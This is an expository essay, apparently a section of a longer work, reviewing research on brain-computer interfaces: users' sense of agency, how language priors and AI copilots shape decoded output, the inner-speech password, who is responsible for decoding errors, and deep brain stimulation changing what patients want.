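*Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues) reports this experiment with a man who had lost the use of his hands in a diving accident. He had 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand. A decoder identified which of four movements he was attempting: opening the hand, closing it, bending the thumb or straightening it. A sleeve of electrodes could then stimulate his forearm muscles so that his own hand moved. He had already spent more than 800 hours as a participant.

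On each trial, a voice named a movement and the participant tried to make it. A screen hid his real hand and showed a virtual hand in its place. When the decoder correctly identified the attempted movement, the system produced either that movement or its opposite. He then answered yes or no to the question "Are you the one who generated the movement?" and rated his confidence from 0 to 100.

In one version, the virtual hand moved while the sleeve buzzed without moving his real hand. In another, his real hand moved while the virtual hand stayed still. In the last, both moved, and the team chose separately whether each hand's movement would match the one he attempted.

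| What he saw | What his hand did | Trials | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching movement | Nothing | 83 | 93.8% |
| Opposite movement | Nothing | 72 | 5.2% |
| Still hand | Matching movement | 154 | 97.5% |
| Still hand | Opposite movement | 89 | 8.8% |
| Matching movement | Matching movement | 117 | 100% |
| Opposite movement | Matching movement | 127 | 68.9% |
| Matching movement | Opposite movement | 101 | 52.2% |
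| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 103 | 7.6% |

The comparator account predicts these results. He judged nearly every movement that matched his attempt to be his own, and nearly every opposite movement not to be. When what he saw and what he felt disagreed, the felt movement influenced his judgment slightly more. He was also much less confident on those trials, averaging below 60, compared with 84 when everything matched.

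Even on the opposite trials, his brain signals had started the movement, because the system waited for them before doing anything. When he answered "no", he apparently took the question to be about which movement occurred as well as what started it.

The percentages also come from trials that went well. The team kept 846 of 1,408 trials, excluding those in which he didn't hold the right signal for at least 0.6 seconds. It also dropped 128 trials from a session in which he consistently reported trouble with the system and no sense of agency. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of the effect of feedback, but the resulting figures don't measure how often he felt in control when he used the system.

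### How feedback changes the brain signal

The feedback also affected the decoder's output. The output for the movement the man was attempting grew stronger when his hand made that movement. When his hand did the opposite, that output weakened and the output for the wrong movement rose. Seeing the virtual hand move had no detectable effect of this kind.

The recordings suggest why. Before the hand moved, activity in his motor cortex depended on the movement he intended. Once the hand was moving, the activity reflected the actual movement more than the intended one. The decoder was therefore partly reading the device's own effect on him, so he and the device were influencing each other. This coupling makes the user's signal easier to read when the movement is correct, but it makes a wrong movement harder to correct. It also complicates accident investigations, because an engineer would have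 to use the recording from before the hand moved to find out what the user had intended.

Serino and colleagues also think that the sense of agency may improve decoding. On trials where the participant felt the right movement but saw the wrong one, the decoder's output was stronger when he said yes than when he said no, although the feedback was the same. But a clearer command might instead have both strengthened the decoder's output and left him more convinced that he had acted.

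An experiment with artificial touch shows how much bodily feedback can matter. Another man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robot's fingers touched something, other electrodes stimulated the part of his brain that handles touch, and he felt the contact in his own palm and fingers. He had to pick up objects and put them on a platform as fast as he could.

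With artificial touch, his median time for a successful attempt fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, mostly because grasping took 4.6 seconds instead of 13.3. He didn't succeed more often. He had practised such tasks for about two years, so the gain in speed is unlikely to be a beginner's progress, and a separate test showed that the decoder worked no better on the days with touch. He finished only one of 108 attempts without touch in under five seconds, the test's standard for an able-bodied person, compared with 15 with touch.

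This experiment measured performance, so it is evidence about how well people control a device, not about whether the device's actions feel like their own. Together with the muscle-stimulation results, it suggests that restoring sensation is a good way to improve both. A user who can feel what the device is doing has more information for guiding it and better grounds for thinking that she is in control.

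### What happens before the movement

If the brain makes its prediction before the result arrives, something that happens before a movement should affect how the movement feels. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, looked for such an effect in recordings from the man with the muscle sleeve. They used the trials in which what he saw conflicted with what he felt, because the feedback alone explained little about his answers in those trials.

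Electrical activity in the motor cortex rises and falls rhythmically. In the rhythm of eight cycles a second, the team found that trials on which he later said yes tended to differ from those on which he said no in the point the cycle had reached about a quarter of a second before the movement. The strength of the rhythm made no difference. The same conflicting evidence could therefore lead to either answer, depending partly on the state of his brain before his hand moved.

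A related pattern appeared in 30 healthy people who used imagined movements to control a virtual hand through scalp electrodes, and in ten others who lifted a finger while watching a virtual hand. In the larger group, the pattern was strongest in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. When the rhythm there was at a favourable point, the area's activity was more closely linked with activity elsewhere in the brain once the hand moved. Bertoni and colleagues propose that the rhythm regulates how predictions travel from motor areas to sensory areas. The evidence so far is correlational. A stronger test would be to shift the rhythm from outside and see whether people's answers changed.

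Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied an earlier step, the moment when the same man felt he intended to move. This time he chose when to squeeze a ball, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. He watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and after each trial he reported where it had been when he intended to move, when his hand moved or when he heard the tone. The researchers could close his hand without any intention on his part, detect his intention but leave the hand still, or leave out the tone.

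When he intended to close his hand and it closed, he placed his intention only 71 milliseconds before the movement. When his hand stayed still, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when it moved. When his hand closed without his intending it, he placed the movement about 170 milliseconds later than when he intended it. He therefore perceived an intention and the movement that carried it out as closer together in time than when either occurred alone. Psychologists had already found a similar shortening of the perceived time between voluntary actions and their effects. They call it intentional binding, and many use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency because participants don't have to say whether they felt in control.

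On average, cells in his motor cortex began to fire more at about the moment he reported the intention, give or take 120 milliseconds. Earlier research had found activity in other frontal areas 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before people reported intending to move. A motor cortex implant might still act before its user feels ready, because the decoder used the pattern across all the electrodes, which changed before average firing increased. The decoder's output began to distinguish intended from unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand closed, about half a second before he reported the intention.

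A more sensitive decoder might therefore close his hand before he felt he had decided to. He might then feel that the device had acted for him, or he might remember the intention as coming earlier and notice nothing. The experiment didn't test this. The exact times may also be unreliable, because he placed both movements and tones about half a second too early. Noel and colleagues suggest that his injury or his long training with the device may have changed his sense of timing.

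### When the feeling is wrong

The man with the sleeve was good at noticing when the system did the opposite of what he wanted. People find it harder to notice that they aren't in control when the result is what they intended. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) tested 15 healthy people who moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the brain signals. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

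When the cursor followed their signals without added delay, participants said they had controlled it on 84% of trials. A delay of 3.75 seconds reduced this to 58%, and reversing the cursor's direction reduced it to between 20% and 34%, depending on the delay. When the cursor moved at random, regardless of their signals, participants still claimed control on an average of 39% of trials, though individuals varied widely. They did so more often when the cursor happened to go the right way. After the team accounted for the cursor's direction, how well the program had decoded participants' signals explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers.

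These volunteers' hands didn't move, so they had no movement to feel and could judge only by the screen. This result is therefore compatible with the finding that felt movement counts for more than seen movement. Evans and colleagues conclude that people in this situation mostly infer control afterwards, by comparing the result with their goal. In the comparator account, the brain instead compares the result with a prediction made from the command. Many researchers now think that the brain combines both kinds of evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

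Predictions are probably less reliable with a brain-computer interface than with one's own limbs. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, point out that these interfaces give no bodily feedback, are harder to control and tire their users. The interfaces are also slow. People notice when the result of a bodily movement is delayed by 150 to 300 milliseconds, but in the cursor experiment delays of up to a second made no detectable difference to how much control participants felt.

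The system took several seconds to respond, and Bertoni's team used this delay to deceive its 30 healthy volunteers. The volunteers first trained with a working system. Then, on two-thirds of the trials in the main experiment, the computer chose when the virtual hand closed, regardless of their brain activity. The volunteers rated their control over these movements at 5.75 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.57 for the movements they really controlled, a difference small enough to be chance. They felt about as much control over the fake movements as over the real ones, though the ratings don't show how strong that feeling was, because the researchers had asked them to treat 5 as a midpoint. When the researchers revealed the deception afterwards, all the volunteers said they hadn't noticed it.

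Seventeen of the 30 volunteers gave significantly lower ratings when the hand took longer to close. The delay didn't indicate whether they were in control in this experiment, although delay is a sensible clue in ordinary life, where a light that comes on ten seconds after someone presses a switch probably has another cause.

In 2015 Wen Wen, Atsushi Yamashita and Hajime Asama had people steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition the computer ignored wrong key presses, which made it easier to get the dot into the square. People reported more control with this help, even though fewer of their commands took effect.

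Other experiments have found that automation weakens the feeling. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, participants reported less control and their intentional binding weakened. The same year, David Coyle and colleagues studied a computer that helped people hit targets with a pointer. Intentional binding stayed intact with some help but declined once the help went beyond a certain point.

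One likely reason for the difference is how much the person still has to do. Someone steering the dot keeps pressing keys and sees it go where she wants, so she can easily overlook the missing commands, whereas someone watching an autopilot can easily tell that it is flying the aircraft. If this is right, people are most likely to overlook help that corrects small errors during a movement, such as a pull that draws a pointer towards nearby buttons. But the experiments differed in their tasks and measures, so the explanation needs a direct test.

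### From movements to decisions

All these experiments concern movements on a screen or in the world. There is much less research on whether people feel in control when a device helps them remember, reason or decide. For *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) searched two large computing databases for work published from 2003 to 2023. A search for "sense of agency" with established terms such as "cognitive augmentation" found only 13 records. A broader search brought the total to 434 distinct research articles. The team judged that 27 of these examined agency in cognitive augmentation, and found a lack of objective ways to measure the sense of agency.

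Villa and colleagues analysed brain recordings from 27 people who played a card game about taking risks, both on their own and with what they believed was help from an AI assistant. Two kinds of brain rhythm differed between these conditions, and the team suggests that such signals could track a person's sense of agency from moment to moment.

A continuous measure of felt control would be useful, because a questionnaire after a task can miss changes during it. But someone who believes that an AI system is helping her may also pay less attention, expect to do better or worry less about losing, and any of these might change her brain activity. To support the proposal, researchers would need to show that the signal follows felt control when attention, expectations and worry stay the same. Even then, the signal would not measure how much the AI system had contributed.

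Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that research in the field starts too late in the process, by asking whether people feel in control of a bodily movement or an outcome, such as a light coming on. Kong wants researchers to also study "Decision-level Agency", the experience of forming an intention and committing to it. A person who decides not to send an angry letter makes no movement and causes no visible event, but she can still feel that the decision was hers. Kong thinks studying this level has become urgent because generative AI can influence people while they are still making up their minds.

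In one implant experiment, a voice told the man to close his hand, and he could feel fully in control of closing it without having decided to do so. In the clock experiment, he chose when to squeeze the ball, but the researchers had chosen the action. Neither experiment tested how it feels when a device affects someone's choice of aim. Some evidence suggests that the decision matters to the feeling of control. Kong cites work in which coercion reduced intentional binding even though people made their movements normally.

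Measuring felt control over decisions will be difficult. Kong notes that intentional binding can also arise because one event predictably causes another, and that it often doesn't match what people say about their control. The cursor experiment exposed a weakness in asking people directly, so researchers would also need to vary the suggestions at random, as with the diner's wine.

### How much a "yes" tells an observer

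The experiments let us roughly estimate how far to trust someone who says she was in control. As with the patient's report in Schneider's chip test, this depends on how many times more likely she is to say "yes" when she was in control than when she wasn't.

For the man with the implant, the ratio was 93.8 / 5.2, or about 18, when he only saw the movement, and about 11 when he only felt it. An observer who had thought he was equally likely to be in control or not should be fairly confident that he was after hearing him say yes. For the volunteers with the cursor, the ratio for faithful versus random movement was 84 / 39, or about 2. The volunteers with the fake virtual hand gave ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, but they rated real and fake control about equally, so their reports were almost no evidence of whether they were in control.

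These figures come from different people and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the devices, but the reason for the pattern is fairly clear. A person's feeling that an action is her own is a good guide when the program does the opposite of what she wants, but a poor one when it produces what she wants without her. Designers of assistive software aim for results the user wants, so the better the software guesses her aims, the less her satisfaction shows how much of the work she did.

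The high ratios also depend on one man. Three of the papers, on feedback, brain rhythms and the timing of intention, use recordings from him, so they don't confirm one another independently. Hundreds of trials measure his responses precisely, but they can't show how much other users differ. He was exceptionally practised, and his brain may have reorganized after years of paralysis. He may also have learned to recognize each movement from the tingling of the sleeve on his skin, which other users might be unable to do. The experiments with healthy volunteers address some of these doubts, but scalp electrodes give a much cruder signal than an implant, and imagining a movement may differ from attempting one.

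Even this unusually skilled user was sometimes wrong about whether he had generated a movement. When the screen showed the movement he had attempted but his real hand did the opposite, he said he had generated the movement about half the time. When his real hand did what he had attempted but the screen showed the opposite, on 31% of trials he denied generating it. The researchers could identify these errors only because they knew what he had attempted and what the system had then done. In everyday use nobody sets up that comparison, and finding out who acted means measuring how much of the result came from the person and how much from the program.

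## How much of a shared action comes from the person

The smallest shared action to measure is a single letter. Suppose a paralysed woman is spelling a message through an implant, and the decoder has narrowed the next letter down to "q" or "e". Her brain activity fits an attempt at "q" slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.4. But the decoder also uses a language prior, which is a language model's estimate of which letter comes next. The prior gives "q" a probability of 0.02 and "e" a probability of 0.30. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence, multiplies them:

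- q: 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012
- e: 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.120

The brain signal pointed to "q", but the system prints "e", which has about 91% (0.120 / 0.132) of the two letters' combined weight.

The signal favours "q" by 1.5 to 1 and the prior favours "e" by 15 to 1, so "e" comes out ahead by 10 to 1. To get a "q", the woman would need to produce a signal that favoured it by more than 15 to 1, or about 0.94 to 0.06. The prior usually helps her, because brain signals are noisy and, if the prior is accurate, most people who produce this signal at this point in a sentence want an "e". But someone spelling an unusual name has to produce a much clearer signal than someone spelling a common word.

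Designers can also make the prior count for more or less. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, use a rule with an adjustable weight, α:

weight of a letter = signal × prior^α

The larger α is, the more influence the prior has. If α is 0, the prior has no effect, and if α is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. In the example, the woman gets "e" instead of "q" once α passes about 0.15, though she would probably never see this setting.

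A fixed vocabulary is the most extreme prior, because every word outside it has a probability of zero, whatever the brain signal. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the Stanford speech implant got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word one. The smaller vocabulary reduces errors by ruling out most of what a user might want to say.

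### Letters the brain signal would have missed

There are two simple ways to measure how much the prior contributed. One is to compare how far the signal and the prior each shift the odds. On a logarithmic scale, the signal in the example moves them 0.41 towards "q" and the prior moves them 2.71 towards "e", so the prior accounts for 87% of the total movement. The other is to remove the prior and see whether the letter changes, which it does here.

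Real spellers seem to depend on the prior much less than this. Gorenshtein and colleagues studied this in an August 2026 preprint, which Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarizes. They used recordings from 47 people with ALS who had typed with a P300 speller, which flashes the rows and columns of a letter grid while the user concentrates on one letter. Scalp electrodes pick up a characteristic response about 300 milliseconds after that letter flashes. The team decoded 3,373 selections again, combining the brain signal with 25 language priors, from simple counts of letter sequences to a model with 46.7 billion parameters.

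On average, the prior accounted for 8.6% of the shift in the probabilities and the brain signal for the rest. The median was only 2.9%, so the prior must have accounted for a much larger share in a minority of cases. In 4.4% of selections, or about 150 letters, the combined system chose the right letter when the brain signal alone would have missed it. The results were similar across the 21 neural language models.

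The share is small partly because a P300 speller repeats its flashes. If each round of flashes favoured "q" by 1.5 to 1, independently of the others, seven rounds would favour it by 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior in the example. A designer can make the speller faster by stopping after two or three rounds and relying more on the prior, but this reduces the person's share of the result. The 8.6% therefore describes one kind of device at one speed. It also comes from old recordings, so it can't show how people would behave if they saw the system predicting their letters.

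The prior's importance also depends on whether one counts letters or messages. If the prior corrects 4.4% of letters at random, about 93% of 60-letter messages will contain at least one letter that the brain signal would have missed. A prior can also introduce errors in letters that the signal had right, so Zhang and Liu count both effects and subtract one from the other. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) lists an earlier experiment in which a letter prior raised selection accuracy from 68.1% to 79.6%, a net gain of 11.5 points, well above 4.4.

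### Why word prediction can save 80% of the typing

Hong and colleagues built ChatBCI, a P300 speller that reduces the number of selections a user has to make. After each letter or word, it sends the unfinished sentence to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and displays up to ten suggested words as extra keys. Someone who has spelled "I would" can choose "like" with one selection. Seven people tried it. Compared with spelling letter by letter, they saved about 53% of keystrokes when copying a sentence they had composed beforehand and about 81% when improvising one from the suggested words.

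This 81% and Gorenshtein's 8.6% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether ChatBCI's users did less of the work than the ALS patients. Gorenshtein's team measured how much a prior changes the reading of a brain signal. In ChatBCI, the language model changes which keys are on the screen, but the program that detects the user's choice uses only her brain signal. She could save four-fifths of her keystrokes and still have made every selection herself.

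She may lose some variety in what she says. *ChatBCI* reports that the improvised sentences averaged 62 characters, so an 81% saving leaves about 12 selections. A choice among ten words conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so 12 choices convey at most about 40 bits. Ordinary English of that length carries about 62 bits, at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. A sentence made entirely of suggested words is therefore likely to be more predictable than one its writer would have produced alone.

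The difference between the two tasks is consistent with this. People who copied a sentence already knew what they had to write, whereas those who improvised were told to start with "H" and use the suggested words, so they could adapt their sentence to the words on the screen. The number of keystrokes saved doesn't measure how much of the message came from the suggestions. Researchers could measure that by asking people what they want to say before showing them any suggestions, then comparing the answer with what they write.

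### What the UCLA copilot had to work out

Movement is easier to analyse than language because researchers can time each stage of it. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down, all wearing caps of scalp electrodes. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg to send a pointer left, his right leg to send it right and both legs to send it up. He kept still to send it down. He had to bring the pointer to one of eight small targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second.

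The AI copilot used the pointer's position and the velocities that the decoder had extracted from the brain recording to infer which target he was aiming for. It didn't receive the recording itself or the correct target. It gave each possible target a probability and pulled the pointer towards the more likely ones. The team had trained it in a simulation that rewarded movement towards the correct target and penalized movement away from it.

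The preprint reports that the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute with the copilot. The published abstract, which Special Education Today quotes, gives 3.9 times. The copilot helped most at the end of the movement, because people could already get the pointer to the target but couldn't stop it there with such a noisy signal. The time they took to reach the target did not fall significantly, but the median time they took to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

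In the second task, the same man steered a robotic arm over a table with four coloured blocks and four crosses, which a camera and an object-recognition program located. The arm automatically picked up a block when the gripper came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of it, and put the block down when the gripper came that close to a cross. The copilot therefore inferred what he wanted mostly from where he had steered. It also used the direction he was moving in, but only in some early attempts.

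He had to put each block on its assigned cross in a set order. Over seven attempts, 93% of the blocks ended up on the right cross, and each attempt typically took about six and a half minutes. He could pick up a misplaced block and move it again, so the 93% may include blocks he first put in the wrong place. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he couldn't complete the arm task at all without the AI.

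The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives figures for a simpler task with one block at a time. He succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and in 10 of 32 with the copilot. The rate with the copilot is much lower than 93%, probably in part because he had only 40 seconds of movement and one chance to put the block down. According to the supplement, two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day but did not produce clear enough signals for the four commands. The results therefore show only what a copilot can do for someone with usable signals.

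The copilot needed the man's input to determine which block to move where, so the fall from 10 successes to none without it doesn't mean that it did all the work. When success requires both contributions, dividing it into percentages makes as little sense as asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Lee and colleagues expect future copilots to take over more of the arm's path, but warn that sharing control throughout a task may reduce the user's autonomy and cause frustration.

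### Replacing the person with noise

Even when nobody can divide the credit, researchers can check whether the person contributed anything by replacing her brain signal with random noise and seeing whether the result gets worse. The program that averaged its pointer position with a participant's would fail this check, since the program alone determined where the pointer ended up. The UCLA arm would probably pass, because if it put the blocks on the crosses at random, one to each cross, only a quarter of them on average would land on the right cross.

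*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the check to programs meant to turn scalp recordings (EEG) into text. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained and tested the programs on the real recordings, on random numbers and on mixtures of the two. With one language model, the person's brain activity made no measurable difference to the score for matching words, which was 13.7% for real recordings and 14.2% for noise.

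Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they used teacher forcing, which gives the program the correct previous word before it guesses the next one. Teacher forcing raised the scores to 39.3% for recordings and 39.7% for noise. It couldn't help a real user, because a system that already had the correct words wouldn't need to decode them. Without it, the programs still wrote fluently. In one example, the person had read a lukewarm verdict on a film, and the program produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

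Despite this failure, EEG seems to carry some information about a sentence, though far too little to reconstruct it. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that eight models also failed on the old recordings. They then recorded people silently recalling the same sentences on several occasions, and measured how closely the signal matched a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning. The best model reached a correlation of 0.17 with real recordings and 0.07 with noise.

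Implanted speech systems are different. Noise could not have produced the results of the man with ALS, who immediately marked over half of his decoded sentences as correct. Still, testing a decoder on noise is easy, and anyone who reports impressive results from a decoder with a strong language model should include that test.

### Confidence in the wrong word

A user could tolerate a decoder's mistakes if it reliably marked the uncertain words. To do this, its confidence has to match its accuracy, so that nine out of ten words it rates at 90% are right. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that current brain-to-text systems are poorly calibrated, and that their confidence scores don't reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. When the researchers artificially improved the probabilities without changing the decoder's best guess, the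 combined system could do substantially better. A language model can only correct an uncertain word if the decoder marks it as uncertain and supplies some good alternatives.

The prior can make the problem worse. Zhang and Liu studied people listening to speech while sensors outside the head recorded the brain's magnetic fields. Their program tried to identify each three-second stretch of speech from 1,464 candidates. A prior built from the preceding stretches raised its accuracy from 44.4% to 58.8%. They measured the program's confidence by the gap between the scores of its top two candidates.

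They then looked only at cases where the brain signal alone had given the wrong answer. When the right answer had started in second or third place, the prior corrected more cases if confidence was high. It corrected 42% of the least confident quarter and 84% of the most confident. When the right answer had started between 21st and 50th place, the pattern reversed, and the prior corrected about 1.4% of the least confident quarter and 0.5% of the most confident. The reversal matters because nearly half of all the remaining errors had started below 20th place.

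The reversal happens because the prior can push one wrong candidate far ahead of another. The wide gap looks like certainty, but it only shows that one wrong answer suits the context better. When Zhang and Liu kept the two kinds of evidence separate, their program could answer in 74.5% of cases instead of 56.7%, at the same level of reliability. They tested this on recordings, not on anyone trying to communicate, but the same reasoning applies to the letter "e". A display that shows only "91% sure" hides the disagreement. If it showed that the signal favours "q" and the language model favours "e", the woman would know what to check.

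### Inner speech and the mental password

A decoder can also identify every word correctly and still print something its user never meant to say. Most speech implants decode attempted speech, in which users try to move their mouth and throat. This is tiring, so researchers would like to decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with implants and decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying. Inner and attempted speech produced similar activity in the motor cortex, but a component of the signal distinguished them.

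The similarity creates a risk that the decoder will reveal words people meant to keep private. When participants counted shapes on a screen, it could pick up some of the numbers they were presumably saying to themselves, though nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. This is a milder version of Armando's problem in the thought experiment, where the device output a word he had decided to keep to himself.

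Kunz and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained the decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to use inner speech, they added a mental password. The system stayed locked until the user imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang", a phrase people are unlikely to think by accident, and it recognized the phrase more than 98% of the time.

The password lets the user control when the system decodes inner speech, but it does little to stop the unlocked system from outputting stray or badly decoded thoughts. A person who tells a friend that she is happy to see him may also be thinking that he has put on weight. Speakers normally keep such thoughts private by choosing what to say aloud, so a decoder of inner speech needs to give them another way to make that choice for each sentence.

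### Whose sentence is it?

Suppose a woman with a speech implant tries to tell her doctor, "I don't want the operation now," but the system says, "I do want the operation now." Five of the six words are correct. The sentence is also fluent, so the doctor has no reason to ask her to repeat it.

Piumsomboon proposes that users should be able to endorse, contest and override what a system does. This suggests that the sentence might be hers because she accepts it as what she meant, because she could have corrected it afterwards, or because she could have vetoed it.

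A veto only counts if she has a real chance to use it. She can check text on a screen before approving it, but a synthetic voice that speaks while she is still forming the sentence could only give her that chance by becoming slower and less like conversation. The newest systems are moving toward this kind of voice. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes one from 2025 that decodes speech in steps of 80 milliseconds. Even with text, she has to spot one wrong word among six, and rejecting it may be laborious. ChatBCI's users took about 35 seconds per selection when they improvised, including time to think, so deleting one word and choosing another would take over a minute. She may let an error pass simply because she is tired. Her silence gives the doctor some reason to treat the sentence as hers, but if she meant to refuse, it doesn't mean she consented.

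Correction works well when the consequences are reversible. The man with the robotic arm could move a misplaced block, and nobody would hold the first placement against him. The woman can correct the doctor's record if she finds out about the mistake before the operation, but the doctor then has two contradictory sentences from the same machine and must decide which to believe. People could also abuse corrections. Someone who insulted her brother, for example, could blame the decoder for words she meant. Stored scores would help in both cases. If they show that the woman's brain signal favoured "don't" and the language prior tipped the result to "do", they support her correction. But storing them also creates a record of what she tried to say, which other people may want to read.

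Endorsement is the most convincing test of ownership. The woman would reject the sentence as soon as she understood it, so it isn't hers, however many chances she had to stop it. By the same test, a suggested word can become hers, as "abstruse" became the conference speaker's, even if a language model supplied most of the letters.

The difficulty is that nobody else can observe what she would accept on reflection. The doctor can only ask, and her answer may pass through the same decoder. How strongly she feels that she produced the sentence won't settle it either, because people often feel in control of results they didn't cause. It is better to ask a differently worded question and let her answer by another route, such as an eye movement. Suppose that 1 in 20 decoded sentences reverses her meaning and that 1 in 20 of her eye signals also goes wrong, for unrelated reasons. Among the sentences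 she appears to confirm, only about 1 in 360 would then be wrong:

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0028

The numbers are invented, and the check doesn't help if both answers are wrong for the same reason, for example because she misheard the question. It takes a few seconds, which is too long for casual conversation but worthwhile for consent to surgery, a will or a statement to the police.

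Responsibility depends more on who could have prevented the harm, and how easily, than on these percentages. If a prior contributes 8.6% of the shift in a typical letter, its designers don't carry 8.6% of the blame for every sentence, because a single letter or word can reverse the meaning. The woman could have prevented the harm only if she had time to read the sentence and an easy way to reject it. If she had both and let the sentence through anyway, she is partly responsible, like someone who signs a letter without reading it. The doctor knew that a machine was producing the words and could have asked again before booking an operating theatre.

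The makers are most responsible when they give users no practical way to check the output. Without a language model, a weak signal might have come out as "I do wa the opera now", and the doctor would have asked the woman what she meant. The language model removes many errors, but it also removes these visible signs of trouble. Whoever adds it should therefore provide a replacement, such as marking the words where the model's prediction differs from the brain signal. If the makers chose not to show that information, it would be unfair to tell the woman that she should have noticed the mistake.

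## What happens when a device acts on the brain or is taken away

An implant that stimulates the brain can change what its user wants, unlike a speech implant that leaves out a "don't". The philosopher Frederic Gilbert quotes an extreme case from 1999 in the slides for a 2025 talk, *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*. When doctors stimulated the brain of a woman with Parkinson's disease through one electrode contact, she began to cry and said, "I no longer wish to live". The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after they stopped the current. For the next five minutes she laughed, joked and pulled the examiner's tie. She remembered the whole episode afterwards.

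Her doctors could avoid that contact, because the others had no such effect. Knowing what to do is harder when a change develops over months and the patient likes it.

### How a stimulator decides when to act

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons pass thin electrodes through the skull to a target several centimetres deep in the brain. In Parkinson's disease this is often the subthalamic nucleus, a small cluster of cells that helps regulate movement. A wire under the skin connects the electrodes to a pulse generator in the chest, which typically delivers about 130 pulses a second, day and night. Clinicians set the strength, length and rate of the pulses. Researchers still disagree about why the treatment works, though one leading idea is that regular pulses break up abnormal rhythms in the brain. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* lists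 four approved uses: Parkinson's, essential tremor, dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

A closed-loop version also records from the brain and adjusts the current in response. Parkinson's is the only condition for which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved this kind of deep brain stimulation, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. The device tracks beta power, the strength of brain rhythms between 13 and 35 cycles a second. Beta power is high when the patient is slow and stiff, and it falls when medication or stimulation is working. The simplest rule uses one threshold:

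raise the current if β > θ for longer than t; otherwise lower it

Here β is beta power, θ is a threshold that a clinician picks for the patient, and t is a short delay that keeps the system from reacting to every brief fluctuation. In the systems that *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* describes, the software estimates beta power every 100 milliseconds, t is usually 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the current takes about another 250 milliseconds to change. A full response therefore takes about half to three-quarters of a second, so nobody could approve each change in advance. Another common rule uses two thresholds and keeps the current constant while beta power is between them. Under both rules, the clinician sets a minimum and a maximum current, and the software adjusts the current within that range.

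Early results for adaptive stimulation are encouraging. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients used constant and adaptive stimulation at home for two weeks each. As a group, they reported better well-being with adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it, but they knew which kind they were getting. The larger ADAPT-PD trial enrolled 68 people, according to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. Its participants spent more time moving well on the adaptive setting and needed less stimulation. But we can't tell from better movement and well-being whether patients came to want different things.

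### Does stimulation restore a person or change her?

Some patients say that stimulation makes them more themselves. Someone with severe OCD may spend hours washing her hands while wishing that she could stop, so a treatment that removes the urge brings her actions closer to what she wants on reflection. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received stimulation for OCD, and called their 2017 paper *Becoming more oneself?*

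Stimulation can also give a person new wants. In 2014, Dutch doctors described a man with OCD who had always listened to the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs. Some months after his stimulation began, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. The new taste was harmless and he enjoyed it, but when the batteries ran down, he went back to his old music.

Other changes are harder on the people around the patient. Christine Kenneally's 2021 New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a woman who felt 15 years younger after her treatment and ruptured a disc trying to lift a pool table. Another woman walked ten kilometres to an appointment nine days after surgery, and her family told her they grieved for the person she had been. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients about such experiences for their 2017 paper *I Miss Being Me*.

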